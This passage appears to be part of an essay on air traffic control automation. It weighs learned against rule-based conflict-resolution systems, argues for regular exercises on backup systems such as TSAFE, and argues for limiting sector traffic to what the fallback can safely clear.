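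Machine learning would weaken that advantage. Alvarez and colleagues compare learned and rule-based systems partly because learned ones can cope better with uncertainty, but they list verification as a difficulty. They also report that neural networks tested for the successor to TCAS did not match the published standard's balance between safety and unnecessary alerts. A learned system might help choose diversion airports, where people have time to check the answer. A simpler program would be better for the first few minutes, even though its instructions would be less efficient.

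Fallback procedures also become less reliable if nobody uses them. TSAFE's ability to solve conflicts doesn't fade with disuse, but its maps can go out of date, a software update can break its connection to the radios, and staff at a neighbouring centre may no longer know what its automatic messages mean. The British flight-plan failure lasted longer partly because of a password problem and because someone had to drive to the office.

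Regular use would find most of these faults. If a centre ran on its backup for an hour one night each month, it would practise 60 times in the five years between two failures. These exercises would need care, because the Zurich centre was working in a planned fallback mode on a quiet night when two aircraft collided over Überlingen. Before each exercise, the centre should confirm which protections remain and tell neighbouring centres. Night exercises can't test the backup with 45 aircraft, so the centre would need to do that in a simulator, with the old paths, missing data and late messages of a real failure.

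Those tests should also determine how much traffic the sector accepts on an ordinary day. Erzberger's design already includes a similar limit. When storms force flights through a narrow gap, the trajectory server checks that there aren't too many to handle safely if several unexpectedly leave their paths. The same principle would apply to losing the trajectory server itself. If TSAFE could safely clear 35 aircraft from a sector but not 45, the limit should be 35, even if the main software could easily manage twice as many.
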